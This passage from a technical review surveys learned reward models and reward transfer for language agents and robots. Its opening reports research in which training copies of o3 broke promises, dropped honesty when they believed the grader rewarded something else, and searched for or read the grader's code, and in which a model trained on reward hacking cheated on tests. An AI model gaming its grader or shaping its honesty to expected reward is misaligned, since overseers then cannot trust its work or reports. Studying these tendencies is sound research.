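In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 for the late copy and by about 2 for the early copy. Without any documents, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it did when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on its belief that honesty would earn reward.

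The same tendency appeared with matters of style, such as double or single quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, copies from later in the run sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities changed little, so they probably weren't just more responsive to documents of any kind. But the increase varied considerably between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and the others. These results come from coding tasks and copies of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

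Training gpt-oss-120b on reward hacking, which taught it to cheat on tests, raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, copies of o3 also searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of attempts.

A flawed reward is more dangerous when the agent investigates its grader, because the agent could look deliberately for false peaks, where reward is high but true performance is poor, instead of finding them by trial and error. A relearning test would reveal the problem if the new agent's true performance fell, but it would miss a reward-seeker whose grader happened to be right during the test.

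### Does varied training help?

The usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong goal is more varied training. For example, if the coin is sometimes on the left, always running right stops working. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would remove reward-seeking, because doing what the grader rewards still works in every environment that has a grader.

Diverse training may even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which the agent reasons about reward, with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant from a very low initial probability if training is diverse enough.

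Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update on which a strategy pays off adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its odds. In a single environment, a trick that works only there gains 10, and so does a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the 1,000 updates are divided evenly among 100 environments, each trick pays off on only ten updates and gains 0.1. The general habit still gains 10, enough to overtake a trick that was 10,000 times as likely at the start.

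Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several laboratories, offers a formal way to study such changes: the Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it against several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They intend such measurements to test the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject.

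The argument from variety is also incomplete, because doing what the user wants works across environments too. Variety should favour both that and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour reward-seeking over doing what the user wants unless graders sometimes reward something the user doesn't want. In those cases, an agent that follows the user's wishes earns less reward than one that pleases the grader. On this view, an agent trained on a reward model with errors learns both the particular wrong behaviour and the general habit of putting the grader first.

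It is unclear how often this happens in models other than o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A single small replication can't settle the question, and the two models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, but the result is evidence against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

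## AgentRM: scoring tasks the reward model has never seen

A reward model saves more work if it can score tasks unlike those in its training data. ARMAP provides little evidence on this, because even its unseen ScienceWorld tasks came from an environment it had trained on. Best-of-n raised Llama-70B's score on those tasks by about two points. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on three environments and used it to choose among an agent's attempts in six others. They argue that a trained reward model generalizes better to unfamiliar tasks than a trained agent does.

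### Turning final rewards into state values

The training environments are WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. Both the agent and the reward model start from Llama-3-8B. Xia and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate expert trajectories on a quarter of the training tasks, so that it would succeed some of the time. The partly trained agent then explored the remaining tasks, about 12,000, without demonstrations.

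For each task, the agent runs 40 rounds of a tree search much like ARMAP's. In each round, it samples five possible next actions from one state, merges any that are identical, and plays each of the remaining k actions out to the end. The final rewards of these runs then update every state on the path back to the start:

V ← (N × V + sum of the k rewards) / (N + k)

N ← N + k

V is the state's value and N is its number of visits. Suppose a shopping agent has reached a page of search results. So far, the one run from this page has ended with a reward of 0.5, and the four runs from the start of the task have averaged 0.25. The agent now opens three different products, and the runs end with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

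| State | Visits before | Value before | Visits after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 4 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Search results | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.63 |
| First product | 0 | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second product | 0 | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Third product | 0 | – | 1 | 0.00 |

The environment scores only finished runs, but the averaging gives every intermediate state a value too. The reward model learns to predict these values from the text of the run so far by minimizing the squared error. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits because their averages are too noisy.

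A state's value therefore depends on how well the exploring agent usually does from there. A stronger agent might recover from a state where the exploring agent nearly always fails, so the values may not suit other agents.

Xia and colleagues also tried two cheaper scorers. The implicit reward needs no tree. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each task, and a language model π_θ trains on their final rewards. The reward for a single action is then

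r = β log(π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where π_ref is the reference model. With β at 0.05, as in the experiments, an action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.07. The other scorer is a prompted judge, an untrained Llama-3-8B that reads five attempts and picks one.

### Fine-tuning on one environment at a time

In a preliminary experiment, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned either the policy or the reward model on one environment, then tested it on all three. The table shows the change in score.

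| Trained on | Policy: WebShop | Policy: ALFWorld | Policy: ScienceWorld | Reward model: WebShop | Reward model: ALFWorld | Reward model: ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

Fine-tuning the policy raised scores by an average of 20 points in the training environment but lowered them by 33 in the others. Fine-tuning the reward model raised scores in both cases, by 10 points and 4 points respectively. The reward model trained on WebShop helped more in ScienceWorld than the one trained on ScienceWorld did, so some of what it learned was probably general, such as how to recognise a run that is making no progress.

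Xia and colleagues' explanation is that imitation ties a policy to the exact wording of the actions in its training data, while a reward model only has to predict a number. They tested the claim about imitation by changing the command "clean … with" in ALFWorld to "clean … using", along with the matching commands for heating and cooling. AgentGym, which had trained on ALFWorld, fell from 61.9% success to 29.1%. Their own system, which used the reward model to guide an agent that had not been fine-tuned, stayed at 54.5%.

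The contrast also has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning can leave a policy unable to act in an environment at all, whereas a reward model leaves the agent unchanged and only chooses among its five attempts. At worst, it picks the poorest one. The lack of large losses in the right half of the table is therefore partly due to the method's design, and the gains are better evidence that the reward model can judge unfamiliar tasks.

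### Results on nine kinds of task

For the main experiment, Xia and colleagues trained one reward model on all three environments. The agent was Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, and each scorer chose the best of five attempts. The six new environments were BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world), Jericho (text adventures), PDDL (planning puzzles), a maze, and two sets of tasks that use software tools to look things up or edit records.

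| Environment | Test tasks | Greedy | State-value model | Implicit reward | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (seen) | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld (seen) | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| ScienceWorld (seen) | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
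| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The state-value model raised the overall score by 8.8 points. Weighted by the number of test tasks, the gain on the six new environments was about 10 points, slightly more than on the three familiar ones. But two-thirds of the gain on the new environments came from BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. On the other five new environments, the gain was about 5 points.

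On PDDL, all three scorers did worse than a single greedy attempt. This suggests that the randomised attempts were themselves poor, as they were for Llama-70B in ARMAP's ScienceWorld tests. More search raised the PDDL score to 41.4 and the overall score to 63.3. In this search, the state-value model scored each step and the agent kept the five best partial runs.

The same reward model also worked with agents whose trajectories it had never seen. It raised Llama-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9 (a gain of 12.6 before rounding) and Llama-3.2-1B by only 2.9. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that data from a weak agent can help a strong one even more. But Llama-3-70B gained about 16 points on the three familiar environments and only 7 on the new ones, less than the smaller agent's 10.

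Qwen2.5-14B gained 7.2 points on average, but its ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues took pairs of states in which one was clearly closer to the goal and checked which one each scorer rated higher. The reward model was more accurate than the prompted judge in four of the six new environments, including the maze (95% against 66%). It was less accurate on ToolQuery and PDDL, the two environments with the worst losses, which may help explain those losses.

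The reward model no longer helped on tasks further from its training data. On school mathematics problems, best-of-5 scored 79.1 and greedy 81.1, and on harder mathematics and programming problems the two scored within a point of each other.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The damaged policies in Xia and colleagues' comparison had all learned by imitation, and the team left reinforcement learning to future work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provides much of the missing comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a single environment, and tested every agent in all five environments in the study.

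The smaller agents gained an average of 3.3 points in environments they had not trained in, and the larger ones gained 3.4. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of agent and new environment. The largest gain was 18.5 points on WebShop, for a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search engine. Xi and colleagues attribute this gain to better search queries. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole request into the search bar, but after training it searched for the key details.

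Both studies trained on WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results for transfer between these two can be set side by side:

| Trained on → tested on | Imitation | Reinforcement learning, 3B | Reinforcement learning, 7B | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop → ALFWorld | −34.3 | +9.9 | −2.4 | +5.7 |
| ALFWorld → WebShop | −8.4 | +6.6 | +5.7 | −2.1 |

The base models and scoring differ between the studies, and the reward model needs five attempts at each task. Even so, reinforcement learning did about as well as the reward model in new environments, without the collapse that followed imitation. It also gained far more in the environments used for training, raising the 7-billion-parameter agent's ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 92.0. The reward model's transfer advantage in Xia and colleagues' experiment therefore seems to be mostly over imitation.

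Reinforcement learning on one task can still lower an agent's scores on others. After training on BabyAI, the larger agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, and the smaller agent's ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agents came to depend on the list. Training on SearchQA, which helped so much on WebShop, lowered the larger agent's ALFWorld score by nearly 10 points.

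Someone who can retrain an agent on a new task may not need a reward model that transfers well to it. When Xi and colleagues trained a WebShop agent further on TextCraft, a crafting game, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft and its WebShop score stayed within 0.2 points of where it had been. The case for a separate reward model is strongest when the agent's weights are closed or when one reward model has to score many agents.

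### Precog-RM: new agents, but not new domains

Gains in task scores depend on both the quality of the scorer and the quality of the attempts. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scorer more directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

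Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, used this measure to test Precog-RM, which predicts whether an agent's run will succeed. A frozen text encoder converts every action and observation into a vector, and a small trained network combines these into one vector for the run. To score a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labelled runs of that same task, usually four successes and four failures. It averages each group into a typical success and a typical failure, and compares the new run with both:

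P(success) = exp(−d_success) / (exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure))

Here d is the distance between vectors. A run at a distance of 1 from the typical success and 2 from the typical failure gets a probability of 0.73.

Gill and colleagues collected runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. All their tests used tasks held out from training. When Precog-RM was trained on one agent's runs and tested on another's, its average AUROC was 0.795. Training on two agents and testing on the third raised this to 0.835, close to the average of about 0.86 for agents in the training data. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the variety of agents.

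New benchmarks gave the opposite result:

| Training data | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

An untrained network predicts fairly well because the text encoder and the labelled runs already provide much of the information. Training the network on other benchmarks made its predictions worse than no training. Gill and colleagues suggest that this training overwrote useful structure in the encoder's vectors, and they advise against using a trained predictor in a domain missing from its training data.

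This doesn't contradict the AgentRM results, because the two designs differ. AgentRM is an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads the task and the run as text, so it can use what it learned before reward training. Precog-RM's trained part is a two-layer network that starts from random weights and takes only vectors as input. Precog-RM relies on labelled runs to show what success looks like, whereas AgentRM needs none for a new task.

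The baselines also differ. Gill and colleagues test whether a network trained on other domains beats the same network untrained, which is a stricter test than whether best-of-5 beats one greedy attempt. The nearest equivalent for AgentRM is the prompted judge, which is the same base model without reward training. AgentRM beat that judge in five of the six new environments, so its reward training seems to have carried over.

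Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop runs early while training Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, giving each stopped run its predicted outcome as the reward. Because Precog-RM transfers between agents, some of the labelled examples could come from a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B. This saved 47% of the training computation, but the agent's success rate rose from 20.8% to only 31.9%, compared with 35.0% without early stopping. A more cautious setting, which used only the agent's own runs as examples, saved 10% with no measurable loss in success rate.

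No scorer can predict an outcome that is still undecided when it scores the run. To measure this limit, Gill and colleagues cut medical runs off just before the diagnosis and had the agent diagnose the case ten more times. GPT-5-mini was consistently right or consistently wrong in 40% of runs, which caps AUROC at 0.89. The much newer GPT-5.6-Terra was consistent in 95% of runs, which raises the cap to 0.99. Outcomes may therefore be more predictable in principle for stronger agents, although the judges discussed earlier tended to accept more failures from them.

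### Best-of-Q: choosing single actions on new websites

A scorer can also compare actions before the agent takes them, which matters on live websites, where an agent can't always go back. In *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026), a frozen vision-language model proposed three actions at each step. A small network with about 11 million parameters estimated each action's chance of leading to success, discounted for delay, and the agent took the highest-scoring action. The network learned from recorded runs, some of which included random choices among the proposals.

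On WebVoyager, a set of 590 tasks on 15 real websites, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38.8% to 55.7% and that of GPT-4.1 from 82.4% to 88.8%. GPT-4.1 gained fewer points but avoided a larger share of its failures, 36% against 28%. Choosing at random among three proposals lowered GPT-4.1's success rate to 72.1%, so the improvement came from the scores.

To test transfer, Biré and colleagues trained the scorer on two other flight-booking sites and a cruise-booking site, then used it on Google Flights with the 7-billion-parameter agent. The agent succeeded on 42.7% of tasks, compared with 48.3% when the scorer had trained on Google Flights and 26.2% with no scorer. About three-quarters of the scorer's benefit carried over, though the margins of error are around six points. Booking a flight on another site is also a much smaller change than going from customer service to medicine.

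Transfer between agents was weaker in Best-of-Q than in Precog-RM. A scorer trained on GPT-4.1's runs raised the 7-billion-parameter agent only to 43.1% and barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-72B's result (69.5%, against 69.1% without a scorer). A likely reason is that each agent proposes different actions in different situations, and Best-of-Q has no labelled examples to help it adjust.

Biré and colleagues argue that poor proposals limit the method more than poor scoring does, but both were a problem on one flight search that the smaller agent always failed. The correct action, judged from a successful GPT-4.1 run, was missing from the three proposals in about half of the steps. When it was there, the scorer chose it only 27% of the time, no better than picking one of the three at random.

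### Progress advantage: step scores from an existing model

The approaches so far all train a scorer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes comparing two existing versions of a language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An action that training made more likely presumably tends to lead to reward.

The argument extends the earlier one-step formula for a policy with a KL penalty to tasks with many steps. Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a, less later penalties, takes the place of the learned reward. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is

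π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

V(s) is the value of the state, and it is also the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

The left side is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Oh and colleagues call it the progress advantage. If training raised the probability of checking a refund policy from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered the probability of paying out immediately from 0.3 to 0.1, the logarithms of the probability ratios are 1.39 and −1.10.

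This is the same ratio as AgentRM's implicit reward, but without the extra training. Earlier work treated the ratio as the reward itself, which is only justified when actions have predictable results, and a customer's reply isn't predictable. Reading the ratio as an advantage is still valid because Q already averages over the possible replies.

Oh and colleagues tested it on two 2026 models, with eight attempts per task on four agent benchmarks:

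| Agent | Greedy | Average attempt | Best trained reward model | Progress advantage | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 33.4 | 33.1 | 33.6 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

The improvement over greedy decoding came entirely from WebShop and a set of airline customer-service tasks. On the other two benchmarks, progress advantage matched greedy decoding or did worse. With Qwen3.5-9B on AgentDojo, for example, a single greedy attempt succeeded 94.8% of the time, and the attempt chosen by progress advantage succeeded 91.8% of the time. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which inflates the results. They report, however, that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

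Progress advantage predicted success on the airline tasks with an average AUROC of 0.78 across four agents, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted as a judge. On a larger set of retail tasks, the judge was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.69 for progress advantage. Progress advantage also worked when Gemma4-4B and its base version scored other agents' airline runs, with an AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.73 for Qwen3-14B's.

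The derivation assumes that training reached the best policy for its reward and that the reference is the model from which training started. Developers often don't release that model, so Oh and colleagues usually substituted an earlier public version. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With the true reference, progress advantage picked a successful run for every test puzzle. With a substitute, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points.

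The score also depends on the reward the developer used. If reinforcement learning taught a model to aim for high marks from its grader, as seems to have happened with the later copies of o3, progress advantage will give high scores to actions aimed at those marks in every new task where the model takes them.

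## Moving a reward to changed dynamics, new objects and other robots

The language agents above faced new tasks. A robot may instead face the same task in a world where its actions have different results. A reward that worked perfectly in training can then favor the wrong actions.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a corridor. In training, left leads to the goal square and right to a dead end. The true objective is to reach the goal, but the learned reward gives 1 for choosing left. If someone then reverses the layout, the learned reward still gives 1 for choosing left, which now leads to the dead end.

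| Choice | True reward, goal on the left | Learned reward | True reward, goal on the right | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The false peaks that McKinney and colleagues found were in places with little data, so more data could have removed them. But more runs in the original corridor would not help distinguish a reward for choosing left from a reward for reaching the goal, because the two always happen together there. One labelled run in the reversed corridor would be enough to tell them apart.

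### What an expert's behaviour leaves open

Most of the theory on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind GRACE, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The inference needs an assumption about how the expert chooses. If the learner assumes only that the expert takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. A common assumption is therefore that the expert favours better actions without always taking them:

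π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is roughly the return the expert expects after taking action a. At the fork, this expert goes left 73% of the time, so a learner who watches many choices can work out that left is worth 1 more than right. The learner still can't tell whether the expert values the left turn itself or the goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards such behaviour fails to distinguish. Two rewards produce the same expert if they differ only by potential-based shaping and by changes that leave each action's average reward the same:

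Σ P(s′|s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′|s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

The sums run over the states s′ that the action can lead to, and P gives their probabilities. This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the expert acted, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies as the true reward does. But the averages depend on P, so rewards that were equivalent in that environment can rank policies differently when the dynamics change.

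Their example is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other three actions slip in the same way. In this example, R₁ could give 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. R₂ could give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

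| Action | Average R₁, slippery floor | Average R₂, slippery floor | R₁, dry floor | R₂, dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both rewards make an expert go right on the slippery floor, but R₂ makes a new agent go left on a dry floor, where every step goes where the agent intends.

Skalse and Abate prove that no method can rule this out using only the expert's behaviour in the old environment. Even if the dynamics differ in only one state, a reward inferred from that behaviour isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in the new environment. They also measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the new dynamics, the rewards that fit the old behaviour always include some that are the maximum distance apart.

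Under the theorem, a reward can depend on where an action led and can be any size. If the agent slips only 2% of the time, R₂ has to give 99 for a diagonal move to keep the same average of 1. A designer who knows that no single step is worth that much can rule out R₂. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards, for example to simple or sparse ones, can avoid some of their negative results, but this only helps if the true reward also meets the restriction.

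A change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Shaping can add γ × 100 to the reward for one step and subtract 100 from the next, and the two changes cancel once the second is discounted by γ. If a new agent uses a discount factor of 0.98 with a reward shaped for 0.99, they no longer cancel, and the agent overvalues the first step by 1, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

Labelled trajectories can carry more information than an expert's choices. A judge who compares two runs on the slippery floor sees where each step ended, and this can distinguish R₁ from R₂ because they disagree about whether a diagonal step is better than a straight one. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards agree on every gamble between trajectories from the same starting state, they differ only in scale and potential-based shaping, and neither difference can change the best policy under any dynamics.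 Exploration data should therefore include the outcomes that new dynamics will make common, even if they are accidents in training. No such accident happens at the fork, so only a changed layout can supply the missing evidence.

### Two experts in different dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards of limited size that depend only on the state and the action. This restriction excludes R₂ but not the faulty reward at the fork, which is a shaped version of the true reward. If the goal square has a potential of 1 and there is no discounting, shaping moves the reward of 1 from the goal to the step that leads there. A bonus computed as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) follows the goal when the layout changes, but once a learner has stored it as a fixed reward for "left", it stays on the left.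 Potential-based shaping is therefore safe under any dynamics, while a learned reward that has absorbed some shaping may not be.

A second expert in the reversed corridor removes the ambiguity by turning right. Earlier researchers had proved that two experts with the same reward are enough to identify it, up to a constant, if their environments satisfy a matrix rank condition. That proof assumes the learner knows both experts' policies exactly.

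Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use two environments, each with two states, to show how the condition can fail in practice. The expert wants to be in one of the states, but its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and almost none in the second. It therefore acts nearly at random in both, and the opposite of the true reward explains its behaviour almost perfectly. The environments pass the rank test because they differ slightly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, the reversed reward leads a new agent to avoid the state the expert wanted.

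Their guarantee replaces the yes-or-no test with an angle θ. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that its expert's behaviour can't reveal, and θ measures how far apart the two sets point, leaving aside the harmless change of adding a constant. If both experts come within ε of the best possible result under the learned reward, then under any dynamics, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

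ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. At an angle of 60 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.25. At 6 degrees it is 0.0027, so an equally good fit to the demonstrations allows a loss about 90 times as large.

The theorem assumes that both experts share one reward and choose with the kind of randomness described above, and that every state gets some visits. Its bound is very loose. For the most common form of randomness, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, one factor in the bound can be e²⁰, or about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the bound as a worst case.

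A small test showed the predicted pattern. Two experts crossed a grid, one with wind from (or towards) the north and the other with wind from (or towards) the east. The learned reward was then tested in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped around. Stronger wind made the two experts' environments more different, and the learned reward transferred better.

A reward learned from a single expert also has a guarantee, but only for dynamics close to the expert's. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the limit on reward size excludes extreme cases such as the reward of 99 for a diagonal step.

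Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one expert can be enough for all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state. Such a reward can't depend on choosing "left" at the fork, since "left" is an action, and it can't express objectives such as using little energy. Their result also needs a rank condition on how the expert moves between states, which they show holds with high probability for large random environments. Their random model initially assumes that any state can lead to any other, which isn't true of a robot arm, but they extend the analysis to environments with some known obstacles.

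These results imply that, when collecting exploration data, the differences between environments matter more than the number of environments. Repainting the corridor's walls ten times would not reveal that rewarding "left" is a mistake, but reversing the corridor once would.

### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to choose carefully which environment to collect them in next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making this choice. The learner has a fixed list of environments and collects demonstrations in one at a time. In a warm-up phase, it goes through the list in order to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

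An environment is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would change how the expert behaves in that environment. After many demonstrations in corridors with the goal on the left, another such corridor would add little, so the method would choose the one with the goal on the right.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this term. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is.

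They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations and a list of ten environments. In the "even" lists, all the environments differed from each other about equally, while in the "uneven" lists some were similar to each other and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the loss in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

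| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even lists, most of the improvement came from learning from several environments, and choosing among those environments added little. The choice mattered much more in the uneven lists. The warm-up that the proof requires made the results slightly worse.

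The last two rows are evidence against the common argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. When the demonstrations came from only one environment, copying the expert's actions worked better in new environments than learning a reward and training on it. Learning a reward worked better only when the demonstrations came from varied dynamics.

In a second test, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. With active choice and no warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations from going through the mazes in turn. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. A pipeline that kept only successful runs would discard this evidence.

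An explorer's behavior wouldn't provide the same evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the user wants. With exploration data, the information has to come from whoever labels or compares the trajectories. The choice of environments should still matter, because a judge can only tell two possible rewards apart by seeing a case where they differ. Villin and colleagues' tests cover only small environments whose states can all be listed, and finding a best policy for every environment takes much more computation as the number of states grows.

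### Causal reward world models: learning which variables matter

Robot researchers mostly try to limit what a reward can depend on, rather than identify the true reward from behaviour. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong et al., 2026) looks for the variables that affect success across many tasks, then has a language model use them to write a reward for each new task.

The aim is to exclude reward terms that sound relevant but mislead the agent. In one task, a pair of robot hands had to open scissors, and a language model added a reward for the scissors being open. The agent learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward without finishing the task.

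To find out which terms matter, Yang and colleagues ran trials on 14 two-handed tasks. They collected reward terms from existing methods, including Eureka, and gave equivalent terms a shared name, so that the position of a pot and the position of a bottle both became "object position". They then changed the weights of the terms, trained a policy on each version and recorded how well it did. Part of one set of trials looked like this:

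| Weight on holding | Weight on grasp force | Weight on rotation | Weight on position | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

Raising the weight on grasp force more than doubled the score, while raising the weight on holding alone made little difference. The score rose and then fell as the weight on position increased. A language model cannot predict these effects from the names of the terms alone.

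A pretrained model for finding causes turns these results into a first map of which variables affect which others and the score. This map contains mistakes because it uses only the final scores. For a catching task, it included the ball's speed, which turned out not to matter, and missed the penalty for a hard impact. Yang and colleagues correct the map with step-by-step records from the same trials, by training it to predict how the variables change. The strength of each link at a given moment is

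lasting strength × (1 + temporary adjustment)

The temporary part can account for brief events, such as a hand touching a ball, but only the lasting part goes into the final map. A link whose lasting part is zero stays at zero whatever its temporary part is. Training also penalises departures from the first map, most heavily where confidence in that map was highest.

For a new task, the language model receives the map as a list of links and is told to use only terms that have a path to the score. On six two-handed tasks not used in the trials, policies trained on the resulting rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the language model guessed the map from the task description instead, the average fell to 9%, so the trials supplied information the model lacked. Removing any one of the main steps in building the map lowered the average to between 35% and 38%.

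Yang and colleagues then built a map from all 20 two-handed tasks and used it for a single robot arm in another simulator, ManiSkill2. They trained policies on the new rewards and reported these success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.64 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.89 |
| Turning a tap | 0.80 |

Eureka needed up to six rounds of revision to reach similar results. The robot and physics engine both changed substantially, but Yang and colleagues chose three tasks whose relevant variables were already in the map. They acknowledge that the method can't handle a task that depends on a variable missing from the map, such as the flow of a liquid. The test therefore shows that known variables can be recombined for a new robot, but it doesn't establish general transfer.

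It also doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the language model writes a new reward from a description of the new task instead of reusing the first robot's finished reward. The map only narrows the model's choice of reward terms.

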